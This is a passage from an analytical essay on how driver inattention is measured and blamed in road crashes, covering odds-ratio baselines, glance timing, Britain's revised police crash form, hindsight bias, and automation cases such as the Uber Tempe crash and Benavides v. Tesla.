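A third of all crashes is still a large share, and some activities are much more dangerous than the average distraction. TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, puts the crash risk of using a hand-held phone at nearly four times that of alert, attentive and sober driving. Virginia Tech reports that the risk rose nearly tenfold for drivers who were visibly angry, sad or agitated, and about thirteenfold for those travelling well above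 the speed limit.

### Compared with whom?

Virginia Tech calls alert, attentive and sober driving "model driving" and presents it as the standard for every factor in the study. A different standard can change the result a good deal, even with the same recordings.

Imagine 1,000 crashes and 1,000 baseline segments that match the published shares. Drivers were distracted in 683 of the crashes and 520 of the segments. Since almost 90% of crashes had some driver-related factor, about 100 had none. Suppose also that 440 of the baseline segments showed model driving and that the remaining 40 showed an undistracted driver who was, say, drunk or speeding. (The split between 440 and 40 is invented.)

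| Distracted drivers compared with | Calculation | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, distracted or not | (683 / 1,000) / (520 / 1,000) | 1.3 |
| All undistracted drivers | (683 / 317) / (520 / 480) | 2.0 |
| Model drivers only | (683 / 100) / (520 / 440) | 5.8 |

The last figure is so high because the comparison removes drunk and speeding drivers from the undistracted group but leaves them in the distracted one, so it counts the risk from their drinking and speeding as risk from distraction. A fair comparison with model drivers would include only distracted drivers who were doing nothing else wrong, which is how the 100-Car researchers calculated most of their main odds ratios. The published figure of 2.0 matches the middle row, so it seems to compare distracted drivers with all undistracted drivers, including those who were drunk or speeding.

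None of the three comparisons is wrong in itself. A driver deciding whether to pick up a phone wants to compare the risk of doing so with the risk of leaving it alone. An insurer might reasonably prefer the comparison with all drivers, since they are its customers.

Research on teenagers also shows how much the measured increase depends on the comparison. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) uses naturalistic recordings to compare how often young drivers turn abruptly at different stages. In the first six months after the learner stage, the rate was 13 times as high as on a learner's permit (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 15.0), when an adult is normally beside the driver. In the following six months, it was 5.8 times the learner rate. New drivers therefore turned abruptly only about 2.2 times as often as they did half a year later.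 The study measured how the car moved, not where the driver was looking, so inattention may explain little of the difference.

### The timing of a glance

An odds ratio for "looking away" averages over glances of every length, in every kind of situation. Klauer and colleagues found that risk at least doubled when a driver's eyes were off the road for a total of more than two seconds in a six-second period, and did not rise significantly for shorter totals. The San Antonio driver looked at the road for about a second at most during his last five seconds, so he would have easily exceeded this threshold.

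But two seconds is not a boundary between safe and unsafe glances. Virginia Tech (2006) pointed out when it announced these results that drivers often cannot predict when it is safe to look away, because the situation can change abruptly. In 2015, Trent Victor and colleagues studied rear-end crashes and near-crashes from the larger American project and found that the timing of a glance matters as well as its length. A long glance can lead to a crash or near-crash while the gap ahead is closing slowly, and so can a short glance just as the gap starts to close fast.

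The earlier example of the navigation screen shows why. The driver followed 1.5 seconds behind another car and needed 1.0 second to respond, which left half a second to spare. If the car ahead brakes during a glance, the follower hits it only if more than half a second of the glance remains. A glance of length L is therefore dangerous only during its first L − 0.5 seconds:

| Glances | Time with eyes off the road | Time in which braking ahead leads to a collision |
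|---|---|---|
| One of 0.5 s | 0.5 s | None |
| One of 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Two of 1.2 s, well apart | 2.4 s | 1.4 s |
| One of 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 1.9 s |

Doubling the length of a single glance away from the road nearly triples the risk. Splitting 2.4 seconds of looking away into two glances reduces the risk by about a quarter, so the total time a driver's eyes are off the road, the measure used in the 100-Car study, doesn't fully account for the risk.

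### Near-crashes as stand-ins for crashes

Crashes are so rare that the 100-Car researchers had to pool them with near-crashes, which made up 439 of the 488 events used to calculate their main odds ratios. They justified this by showing that the vehicles moved in nearly identical ways in crashes and near-crashes.

The drivers may still have differed. A near-crash requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so somebody has to notice the danger. If nobody noticed and the cars missed each other by luck, the researchers called it a "proximity conflict" and left it out of the calculation. The requirement that somebody notice may be one reason why inattention was less common in near-crashes than in crashes, and it suggests that the pooled odds ratios understate how much inattention adds to the risk of a collision.

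This objection applies much less to the later study, which included 905 crashes. It still applies in part, because minor crashes are stand-ins for the fatal crashes people most want to prevent.

### What the cameras miss

The 100-Car study included "lost in thought" in its list of distracting tasks, but video seldom reveals it, so many drivers in the supposedly attentive comparison group must have been daydreaming. If daydreaming is dangerous, that group had more crashes than a truly attentive group would have had, and the visible distractions look safer than they are.

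Better sensors have not made mental distraction easy to identify. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance* tried to detect it from irregular glances at the speedometer. The method was right between 68% and 81% of the time in tests where the researchers deliberately distracted drivers with a memory exercise. Tasks that drew the eyes away produced much the same irregularity, so the method could not distinguish mental from visual distraction.

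The same comparison can also be made without cameras. The Bordeaux researchers applied it to disturbing thoughts and found odds ratios of about 2.5, somewhat higher than the 2.0 for visible distraction, although their figures rely on people's memories.

### Drivers choose their moments

Added crash risk is also hard to measure because drivers choose when to do other things. One aim of UDRIVE's *Risk factors, crash causation and normal driving* (2017), the report of the first large European naturalistic study, is to find out why and when drivers divert their attention from the road. If they mostly do so when driving is easy, a dangerous activity can look harmless.

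Suppose that phone use doubles the risk of a crash in any traffic, and that heavy traffic is four times as dangerous as light traffic. Drivers use their phones 20% of the time in light traffic but only 5% of the time in heavy traffic. For a million segments of each, with invented crash rates, the results would be:

| | Segments with phone | Crashes | Segments without phone | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
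| Light traffic | 200,000 | 4 | 800,000 | 8 |
| Heavy traffic | 50,000 | 4 | 950,000 | 38 |
| Total | 250,000 | 8 | 1,750,000 | 46 |

Across both kinds of traffic combined, drivers on the phone crash only 1.2 times as often as other drivers, although phone use doubles the risk in each kind. Researchers who do not separate the two would miss most of the effect.

Comparing driving in similar conditions can help account for drivers choosing when to look away. Klauer and colleagues calculated separate results for different lighting, weather, roads and traffic, and complex tasks raised the risk in all eight categories they examined. Drivers took on such tasks in daylight and darkness roughly in proportion to how much they drove in each, so they do not seem to choose when to do them based on the light. But a camera cannot capture everything that makes a driver feel it is safe to look down, and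 the main odds ratios in the 2016 study are not adjusted for such differences.

### The dispute over phone conversation

Measuring inattention by added crash risk matters most for talking on the phone. The odds ratio of 1.29 in the 100-Car study was not significantly different from 1. In later pooled naturalistic data, the odds ratio for conversation on a mobile phone was 0.72 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.88), which would mean that drivers are safer while talking. The nearly fourfold risk of using a hand-held phone does not contradict this, because it includes texting and dialling, which take the driver's eyes off the road.

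Experiments seem to contradict it. In research that Lee and colleagues cite, drivers on hands-free calls took 0.3 seconds longer to respond, which would use up more than half of the follower's spare half-second in the example above.

Both findings could be correct. An experimenter decides when the participant talks, whereas drivers on real roads may wait for easy stretches of road to call, leave a longer gap while talking, or hang up when traffic gets heavier. Drivers also keep their eyes roughly forward while talking, and the conversation may keep a tired driver awake. Some callers would otherwise do something riskier, such as reading messages. The protective effect of passengers probably has a similar mix of explanations. Klauer and colleagues suggest that a passenger may spot hazards, but people may also drive more carefully with someone beside them.

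Phone conversations appear to cause few crashes at present, according to the naturalistic figures, which are the better evidence on this question. The figures are unreliable for estimating the risk of taking a call at a busy junction, because the recorded drivers may have sensibly avoided doing so.

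## The view that driver error is produced by roads, vehicles and automation

Drivers in the larger American recording project were doing something distracting more than half the time, and nearly all of those moments passed without harm. Many safety researchers conclude that lapses of attention are a normal and predictable part of driving. If they are right, a lapse alone is a poor explanation for a crash, since the same driver probably had many others that week without crashing. An investigator who finds a lapse still has to explain why it was likely at that place and why it ended in a collision. The answers may lie in the road, the car, the traffic or the driver's employer, which together with the driver make up what these researchers call the system.

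### Two views of error

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts an old view of error with a new one in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006). In the old view, the system is basically safe and unreliable people make it fail, so the remedy is to retrain, discipline or remove them. In the new view, which Dekker favours, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, and finding an error should be the start of an investigation.

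Dekker asks investigators to assume that what people did made sense to them at the time. A driver might, for example, cross a railway without looking because trains hardly ever come. An investigator who takes the old view would call him careless, while one who takes the new view would note that he had learned from hundreds of uneventful crossings not to look, and would ask why the crossing had no barrier or warning light.

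This view is advice about how to investigate, so crash data cannot prove it right or wrong. It is useful if investigators who follow it find things that others miss. A fair test is the crash in which the American woman lost control of her pickup in heavy rain. Investigators gave her speed as the critical reason, and a reader who looked only at that would not learn that her rear tyres were nearly bald.

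In *People or systems?*, Richard Holden (2009) reviewed NTSB investigations of airline accidents and found that in nearly all of them, investigators attributed the accident at least partly to a person. These investigators have far more time and evidence than a police officer at the roadside, so haste cannot explain the pattern. But pilots may well have made mistakes in most of those accidents, and investigators who name the pilot as a cause can also criticise the airline. The review is therefore stronger evidence that investigators look for human error than that they ignore other causes.

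### Roads for drivers who make mistakes

The Safe System approach applies similar thinking to road design. Its best-known early version is Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997. Designers assume that people will make mistakes and that the human body can survive only a limited amount of force, so they try to ensure that an ordinary mistake does not kill anyone.

In practice this often means setting speed limits according to the types of collision that can happen on a road. Where cars and pedestrians mix, advocates recommend about 30 km/h, because most pedestrians survive being hit at that speed. Where cars can meet head-on, the usual figure is 70 km/h. To allow higher speeds, engineers have to separate the two directions of traffic.

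Sweden installed a cable barrier down the middle of many rural roads, and Swedish evaluations found that deaths on these roads fell by roughly three-quarters. Drivers still drift out of their lanes and often damage their cars, but they hit the cables, which are softer than an oncoming lorry. The barrier therefore cannot have worked mainly by making drivers more attentive.

That is strong evidence that the approach prevents deaths, but weaker evidence about causes. Seat belts save people in crashes that had nothing to do with seat belts, and a barrier can make a drowsy driver's mistake survivable even though it played no part in making the driver drowsy.

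### The navigation screen again

In the earlier example, a driver follows 1.5 seconds behind another car at 50 km/h and glances at a navigation screen for 1.2 seconds. The car ahead brakes hard 0.4 seconds into the glance, and the driver hits it at about 27 km/h. The table shows what would have happened after four changes to the driver's surroundings, with both cars braking as hard as before.

| Change | Follower starts braking after | Result |
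|---|---|---|
| The driver can read the screen in 0.6 s | 1.2 s | Stops about 4 m short |
| The gap is 2 s | 1.8 s | Stops nearly 3 m short |
| Both cars travel at 40 km/h, the same 20.8 m apart | 1.8 s | Stops about 0.8 m short |
| The car brakes automatically | 1.3 s | Stops nearly 3 m short |

Each change would have prevented the collision, so the slow screen, the short gap, the speed and the missing brake all pass the counterfactual test, along with the glance. Someone who recorded only "distraction" would have listed one of the five causes.

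The screen's designer influenced how long the driver looked at it. If a driver can look away for half a second after a hazard appears and still react in time, a 1.2-second glance is dangerous only if the hazard appears in its first 0.7 seconds. For a 0.6-second glance, that window is 0.1 seconds. Halving the reading time therefore makes each glance one-seventh as dangerous. The benefit shrinks if drivers look more often, but even three short glances would be less dangerous than one long one.

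A carmaker could sell the screen in this example and still follow NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines. They recommend that drivers be able to use a built-in display with glances that mostly last no more than two seconds, and the 1.2-second glance is well within that limit.

Responsibility for the following distance is harder to assign. The driver chose it, but in dense traffic other cars often move into a longer gap. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, could maintain a two-second gap more consistently than most drivers do.

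### Some drivers crash far more than others

Critics reply that some drivers crash far more often than others who use the same roads and screens. They argue that if the road produced the error, every driver who used it would make that error.

Part of this difference is luck. Imagine 1,000 equally careful drivers who each have an average of 0.1 crashes over some period. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur, gives the expected numbers:

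no crash: 1,000 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 905

one crash: 1,000 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 90

two or more: about 5

Those five drivers, half a percent of the total, would have nearly a tenth of all the crashes. An insurer looking only at the claims might call them accident-prone, although they drive exactly like everyone else.

Some people do drive much more dangerously than others. In the 100-Car study, two women each had more than 450 crashes, near-crashes and lesser incidents, while four cars had none. Luck cannot explain this gap, and differences in how far and where people drove are hardly enough to account for it.

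The same person's driving can also change a great deal with circumstances. In the National Academies' research on teenagers, new drivers turned abruptly far more often after the learner stage, when they were only slightly older, than during it, when an adult normally sat beside them. Rules that restrict when and with whom new drivers may drive are part of the system, so a defender of the systems view can accept that drivers differ and still look for remedies outside the driver.

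The two sides partly explain different things. Differences between drivers help explain who crashes on a given road, while the design of the road and cars has more influence on how many people crash there and how badly they are hurt.

Hauer proposes choosing causes for their use in prevention. A driver's history counts as a cause if a licensing authority can act on it, and a bend counts if an engineer can straighten it or lower the speed limit. This is a sensible way to decide what to record, but it makes the list of causes depend on the available remedies.

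### Britain's new list of factors

Britain has redesigned the form police use to record crashes, partly to follow the Safe System approach and partly to give officers less work. The Department for Transport's *Road safety factors* (2024) reports that a review begun in 2018 recommended replacing contributory factors with "road safety factors", chosen because somebody could act on them. Transport Scotland's *Road safety factors (previously contributory factors)* puts the number of new factors at 35, while the department's documents give 36 or 37.

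The factors fall into six groups: behaviour or inexperience, distraction or impairment, non-motorised road users, road, speed, and vehicles. Distraction shares a group with alcohol, drugs and illness, so the group total doesn't show whether drivers were drunk or on the phone. The old list also combined distraction and impairment. "Ineffective observation", the entry for someone who failed to notice a hazard, is in the behaviour group, so the new form gives no total for inattention.

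That entry is also broader than the ones it replaced. It merges failing to look with misjudging another person's path or speed, and it applies to pedestrians as well as drivers. When the department converted its records of fatal collisions in 2022 to the new list, "failed to look properly" (23% for drivers and riders) and "failed to judge" (11%) became a single entry at 32%.

More surprisingly for a form based on the Safe System, some features of the road no longer have their own codes. Sixteen old factors have no individual equivalent, including defective traffic signals, masked signs, and road layout such as a bend or hill. Officers had recorded road layout in 30 fatal collisions in 2022. The department considers most of the lost detail rare or of little use for analysis, and the form records some road hazards elsewhere. But the American driver who went through a stop sign hidden by leaves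 would be awkward to code in Britain today, because the form includes "ineffective observation" but not "masked sign".

In Transport Scotland's worked example, a car emerges from a pub car park in front of a fast-moving car, which brakes sharply, and a motorcycle hits the braking car from behind. The first car drives off without being stopped. All six factors listed concern what the drivers and the rider did, and none concerns the view from the car park exit. One factor, marked as possible, is that the first driver was "affected by alcohol", although the only evidence of drinking in the description is the pub.

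### What changed with the form

The 2024 figures allow a comparison of the two forms because forces switched at different times. The percentages come from the *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties*. Each is the share of collisions with at least one factor in that group. The department converted entries from the old form to the new groups.

| Group | Old form, 2022 | Old form, 2024 | New form, 2024 |
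|---|---|---|---|
| Non-motorised road users | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Vehicles | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Distraction or impairment | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| Behaviour or inexperience | 63% | 64% | 75% |
| Road | 16% | 18% | 22% |
| Speed | 41% | 40% | 36% |

Little changed while the form stayed the same, so the new form accounts for most of the difference in the last column.

One reason is that officers using the new form record more factors per collision, 2.5 instead of 1.9. If they had ticked every box about a third more often, recorded distraction would have risen from 5% to 6.6%. It rose to 11%, so the extra ticking explains only about a quarter of the increase. Officers also became much more likely to record that someone passed too close (from 1% to 10%) and less likely to call a driver aggressive or reckless (from 26% to 15%).

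In interviews for the Department for Transport, police staff tended to describe the switch as a software update, and few seem to have noticed a change of philosophy. One said, "You tick the boxes on there instead."

The regrouping also changed the headline finding for fatal collisions in 2022. On the old list, the largest group was driver error or reaction, at 56%. After conversion, the largest was speed, also at 56%, because the speed group now included loss of control and aggressive driving. Officers had recorded exceeding the limit in only 19% of the same collisions, and travelling too fast for the conditions in 8%.

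This affects how to read the 2025 figures, which the department published in July 2026. Bodyshop Magazine's *Killed or seriously injured casualties on UK roads rise* reports that "speed alone" contributed to 52% of fatal crashes. Weightmans' *UK Road Casualties Remain Low but Serious Injuries Rise*, a law firm's summary for insurers, more carefully describes the same 52% as collisions with at least one speed-related factor. The figure almost certainly refers to the wide group, and some of those drivers may have been within the limit when they lost control.

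Police recorded alcohol as a factor in 13% of fatal collisions in 2025, drugs in 12% and distraction by a mobile phone in 3%, according to road.cc. Bodyshop Magazine reports that alcohol, drugs or both were recorded in 21%, so about 4% must have involved both. The converted figures for 2022 were 13% for alcohol and 7% for drugs. The increase for drugs could come from more drug-driving, more testing or the new form, and the published totals don't show which.

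The Department for Transport's *Guide to contributory factors (and road safety factors)* (2026) advises caution when comparing the two systems, and the department's *Road safety statistics* keeps their records apart. Since September 2026, the statistics have also shown whether officers assigned a factor to a driver or a pedestrian, which partly restores the distinction lost when the two groups' observation errors were merged. Better evidence about roads and vehicles may have to come from elsewhere. The department's *Road Safety Strategy* includes a plan for a national Road Safety Investigation Branch.

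### Supervising a car that rarely fails

Partial automation is the strongest case for the systems view. A car that steers and controls its own speed leaves the driver to watch for its rare mistakes, and people are bad at this. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

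Driving adds a further problem, because every uneventful trip teaches the driver that watching is unnecessary. A more reliable car gives that lesson more often. The number of crashes depends on both the car and its supervisor:

crashes = failures of the automation × share of failures the driver misses

Making an automated system more reliable may not reduce crashes, because drivers may trust it more and pay less attention. Suppose a system fails 100 times in a million kilometres, its drivers miss 2% of the failures, and every missed failure causes a crash. There will be two crashes. If engineers cut the failures to 10 but drivers miss 30% of them, there will be three. These figures are invented, and a real improvement could easily outweigh the loss of attention.

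Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 people for four weeks and tracked their disengagement from driving (Reagan and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). Drivers whose car could also steer were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The exact ratio is unreliable with so few drivers, but an increase is what one would expect.

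Keeping drivers' eyes on the road may not be enough to prevent crashes in automated cars. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 76 people spent about half an hour on a test track supervising a car whose automation seemed nearly perfect. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did nothing. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle even though they had seen it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

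A camera would have classed those 21 drivers as attentive. They failed because they expected the wrong thing, and their recent experience of the car had given them good reason to expect it. The experiment used a single surprise on a closed track, so 28% is not an estimate for real roads.

Some evidence counts against this view. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings of Tesla owners and concluded that the drivers generally remained vigilant enough to take over when necessary. But the researchers studied occasions when drivers did take over, so their method is poorly suited to finding failures that drivers missed.

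### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The NTSB's investigation found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. When the system recognised an imminent collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited a second before braking, because Uber had programmed in that delay to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking during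 automated driving.

Vasquez had looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), a car covers 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s² would need about 57 metres to stop. In the dark, a person would probably have seen Herzberg later than the sensors did, but the board concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

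The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency, and it traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

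The board put the operator first, which fits Holden's pattern, but it also considered Uber's practices. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and managers seldom checked the camera recordings of its operators. A company can expect some operators to stop paying attention if each has to watch a mostly reliable machine alone for hours and managers rarely check that they are watching.

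Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to quantify a similar division of responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

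Nobody disputed that McGee had looked away. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name Autopilot had misled drivers about what the system could do, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. Tesla's lawyers answered that McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day. The company also said his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. If so, McGee himself prevented Autopilot from doing some of what it might have done to save the victims.

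On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla (凤凰网科技, 2026, citing Electrek), leaving 67% for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. The law firm WSHB calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The 33% is a share of blame. It does not mean that a better design would have prevented a third of such crashes, or that Autopilot supplied a third of the cause. McGee's search for the phone and the design of the system may both have been necessary for the crash, in which case causation can't be divided between them by percentage. Jurors have to assign shares that add up to 100% so that damages can be divided. The NTSB did not have to assign shares in its Tempe investigation, so it could name one failure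 as the probable cause and several others as contributing without weighing them.

Tesla's share of the award was larger than its share of the fault. If the $43 million it owed in compensation was 33% of the total, full compensation was about $130 million. Adding $200 million in punitive damages brings the whole award to about $330 million, and Tesla's $243 million is nearly three-quarters of that. Punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a party with the smaller share of fault may still have behaved badly. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that a company whose conduct was not reprehensible should owe no punitive damages, especially when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

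In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to set the verdict aside or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on Tesla's $43 million.

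The Chamber argues in its brief that the law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Indiana researchers faced a similar question when they had to decide what equipment a normal car had. If the appeal court accepts the Chamber's argument, courts will decide how much of a crash like McGee's they can attribute to design partly by looking at what other carmakers sold in 2019.

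## Whether inattention can be identified without knowing that a crash followed

Both sides in the Tesla case accepted that the driver was inattentive, so the jury did not have to infer it. Most investigators have less evidence. They know that a driver crashed and that a more attentive driver would probably not have, and they may conclude from this alone that the driver was inattentive. Critics object that this reasoning is circular.

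### The circularity argument

The objection has four steps:

1. A driver is inattentive if they give less attention than safe driving requires at that moment.
2. Investigators judge how much attention was required from the fact that the driver crashed.
3. On that reasoning, any driver who failed to respond in time gave too little attention.
4. "Inattention caused this crash" could therefore never have turned out false, so it explains nothing.

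Kujala and Lappi (2021), in *Inattention and Uncertainty in the Predictive Brain*, give the example of a driver who fails to give way to a cyclist while turning, causing a crash. People conclude that the driver was not paying enough attention. Kujala and Lappi argue that a causal explanation needs a way to establish whether a driver is attentive even if nothing goes wrong. Without one, nobody can check whether inattentive drivers fail more often than attentive ones.

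They also point out that crashes are rare. American urban collector roads, which link local streets to main roads, have about 1.38 crashes per million kilometres driven, or one every 725,000 km. A driver's attention must lapse thousands of times over that distance.

Steps 3 and 4 follow from the first two, and step 1 is only a definition. The argument therefore depends on step 2, a claim about how investigators work. That claim is true of a police officer who enters "ineffective observation" because a car is damaged, but not of an investigator who has a recording of the driver's eyes.

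### Definition, coder and sample

Knowledge of the crash can affect a judgment of inattention through the definition used, the person who applies it, or the choice of cases. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

A term's definition depends on the crash if the term could not apply to an uneventful drive. The "critical reason" in the US national survey is an example, because a driver who did the same thing without crashing would not have one. Even when the definition does not depend on a crash, coders who know the outcome may apply it more harshly to drivers who crashed. And if the sample contains only crashes, even fair coders cannot tell whether inattention is more common before crashes than at other times.

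| View of inattention | Outcome in the definition | Coder knows the outcome | Only crashes in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's last failure | Yes, for the critical reason | Yes | Yes |
| A state of mind | Not in principle, often in practice | Usually | Usually |
| Added crash risk | Only for a whole type of behaviour | Usually | No |
| A product of roads and vehicles | Often | Yes | Usually |

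Regan and his colleagues do not mention crashes in their definition of inattention, but an investigator can still use the crash to decide that a driver's attention was "insufficient", the word their definition uses. The systems view has the same problem, because an investigator who blames a slow navigation screen also knows that the glance ended in a crash. Thousands of other drivers may have used the same screen without harm.

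Researchers who measure added crash risk use crashes to decide which behaviours count as inattention. Their definition is not circular, because they judge each type of behaviour over many drives, and the data can contradict their initial classification. The 100-Car researchers, for example, at first counted mirror checks as inattention, then found that drivers crashed less often while making them.

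These studies remain exposed to biased coding, because an analyst watching a video of a crash can see that it is one. Suppose that drivers are distracted half the time, both before crashes and in baseline segments, so that distraction is harmless. Analysts search the crash videos thoroughly and notice 90% of the distraction in them, but notice only 75% of it in the duller baseline segments. They record distraction in 45% of crashes and 37.5% of baseline segments:

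odds ratio = (0.45 / 0.55) / (0.375 / 0.625) ≈ 1.4

With these invented detection rates, the harmless behaviour appears to raise the risk by about 40%. A bias of this size could account for the odds ratio of 1.29 for talking on a hand-held phone, but not for the 8.82 for reaching for a moving object.

### Evidence that could contradict the verdict

A term can refer to an outcome and still be useful. If a bridge collapses under a lorry, an engineer may say that the lorry was too heavy, meaning heavier than the bridge could carry. That explanation would be empty if the collapse were the only evidence for it, but the engineer can weigh the lorry and test the steel, and may find that the bridge should have held.

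The gaze record from the San Antonio crash allows the same kind of check. If it had shown the driver's eyes on the road for the last five seconds, the National Transportation Safety Board would have had little basis for naming the navigation system as the likely distraction.

The Philadelphia driver's eyes were pointed at the windscreen, but the board's investigators concluded that she had disengaged from driving. Without the image of what looked like a phone in her hand, someone determined to find inattention could still have said that she looked without seeing, and no gaze record could have refuted this. A claim that a driver was inattentive is much harder to contradict with evidence than a claim that she was looking at a screen, because inattention includes states of mind that leave no trace.

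It is also reasonable to treat a crash as weak evidence of inattention. In the larger American recording project, drivers were distracted about 52% of the time in ordinary driving and before about 68% of crashes. An investigator who recorded every driver who crashed as distracted would therefore be wrong about a third of the time.

### Judging events after learning how they ended

Investigators who learn that a crash followed would have to be unusually disciplined to update their opinions by exactly the right amount. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning of it.

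Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that gave each group a different outcome, so three of the four read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

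| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate when told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In all 24, people who had been told of an outcome judged it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which suggests that judgements about crashes may be especially prone to it. However, the least likely outcome in the experiment started at 6.3%, far above the chance of a crash during any one glance.

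The ending students were told also changed which facts they thought were important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students told that the British won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. Similarly, a phone in the door pocket may seem significant to an investigator only because they know the car crashed.

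In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. Asking investigators to disregard the crash is therefore unlikely to stop it from influencing their judgment.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason for caution about the size of the effect and about Fischhoff's materials, but psychologists have also found the bias with quite different materials, including some about road crashes.

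In *The Propensity Effect*, researchers showed people traffic situations as computer animations or as text with diagrams. Some participants learned of a driver's error but not the accident that followed, and others learned of both. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animations. The researchers were interested in jurors, who may watch such animations in court, but crash analysts also watch a lot of video.

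Stopping the video before the crash keeps the outcome from the analyst, but the same research suggests that this can cause the opposite error. When an animation stopped shortly before the collision, people who had not seen the ending were more confident that an accident was coming than people who had. The cars' movement seemed to make it inevitable. The researchers did not find this reversal when the animation stopped earlier. But in the navigation-screen example, the glance lasts 1.2 seconds and the car ahead brakes 0.4 seconds into it, so an analyst who stopped the video much earlier would miss the behaviour being judged.

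Hindsight can also distort what an investigator thinks the driver should have done. In a well-known American formula for negligence, from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, a person must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the harm:

burden < probability × harm

Suppose postponing a glance away from the road would cost a driver 0.8 cents in inconvenience, and the glance has a one in 10 million chance of causing $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is 0.5 cents, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the driver is justified in looking. If a juror who knows about the crash estimates the probability at twice that, the expected harm becomes 1 cent, and the same glance counts as negligent. The amounts are invented, but any standard of "enough" attention that depends on risk will shift in this way if people estimate the risk after a crash.

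Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review of research on hindsight bias, add that the bias leads people to settle on a single cause and neglect other reasonable explanations. Encouraging people to consider alternative causes can reduce it. This is an argument for having investigators record several factors on crash forms, as in the Indiana study, rather than one critical reason. Having to record bald tyres, for example, may make an investigator a little less sure that the driver was inattentive.

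### Why agreement between coders is not enough

Researchers often check their coding by having two people judge the same cases. High agreement shows that the instructions are clear, but two coders who both know about the crash can agree perfectly because they share the same bias.

Agreement can also look better than it is. If two coders each record inattention in 80% of crashes, choosing the crashes at random, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the coders actually agree on 84% of the crashes:

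kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

They have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. A study that reported "84% agreement" would give a more flattering impression.

### Inattention as a mismatch

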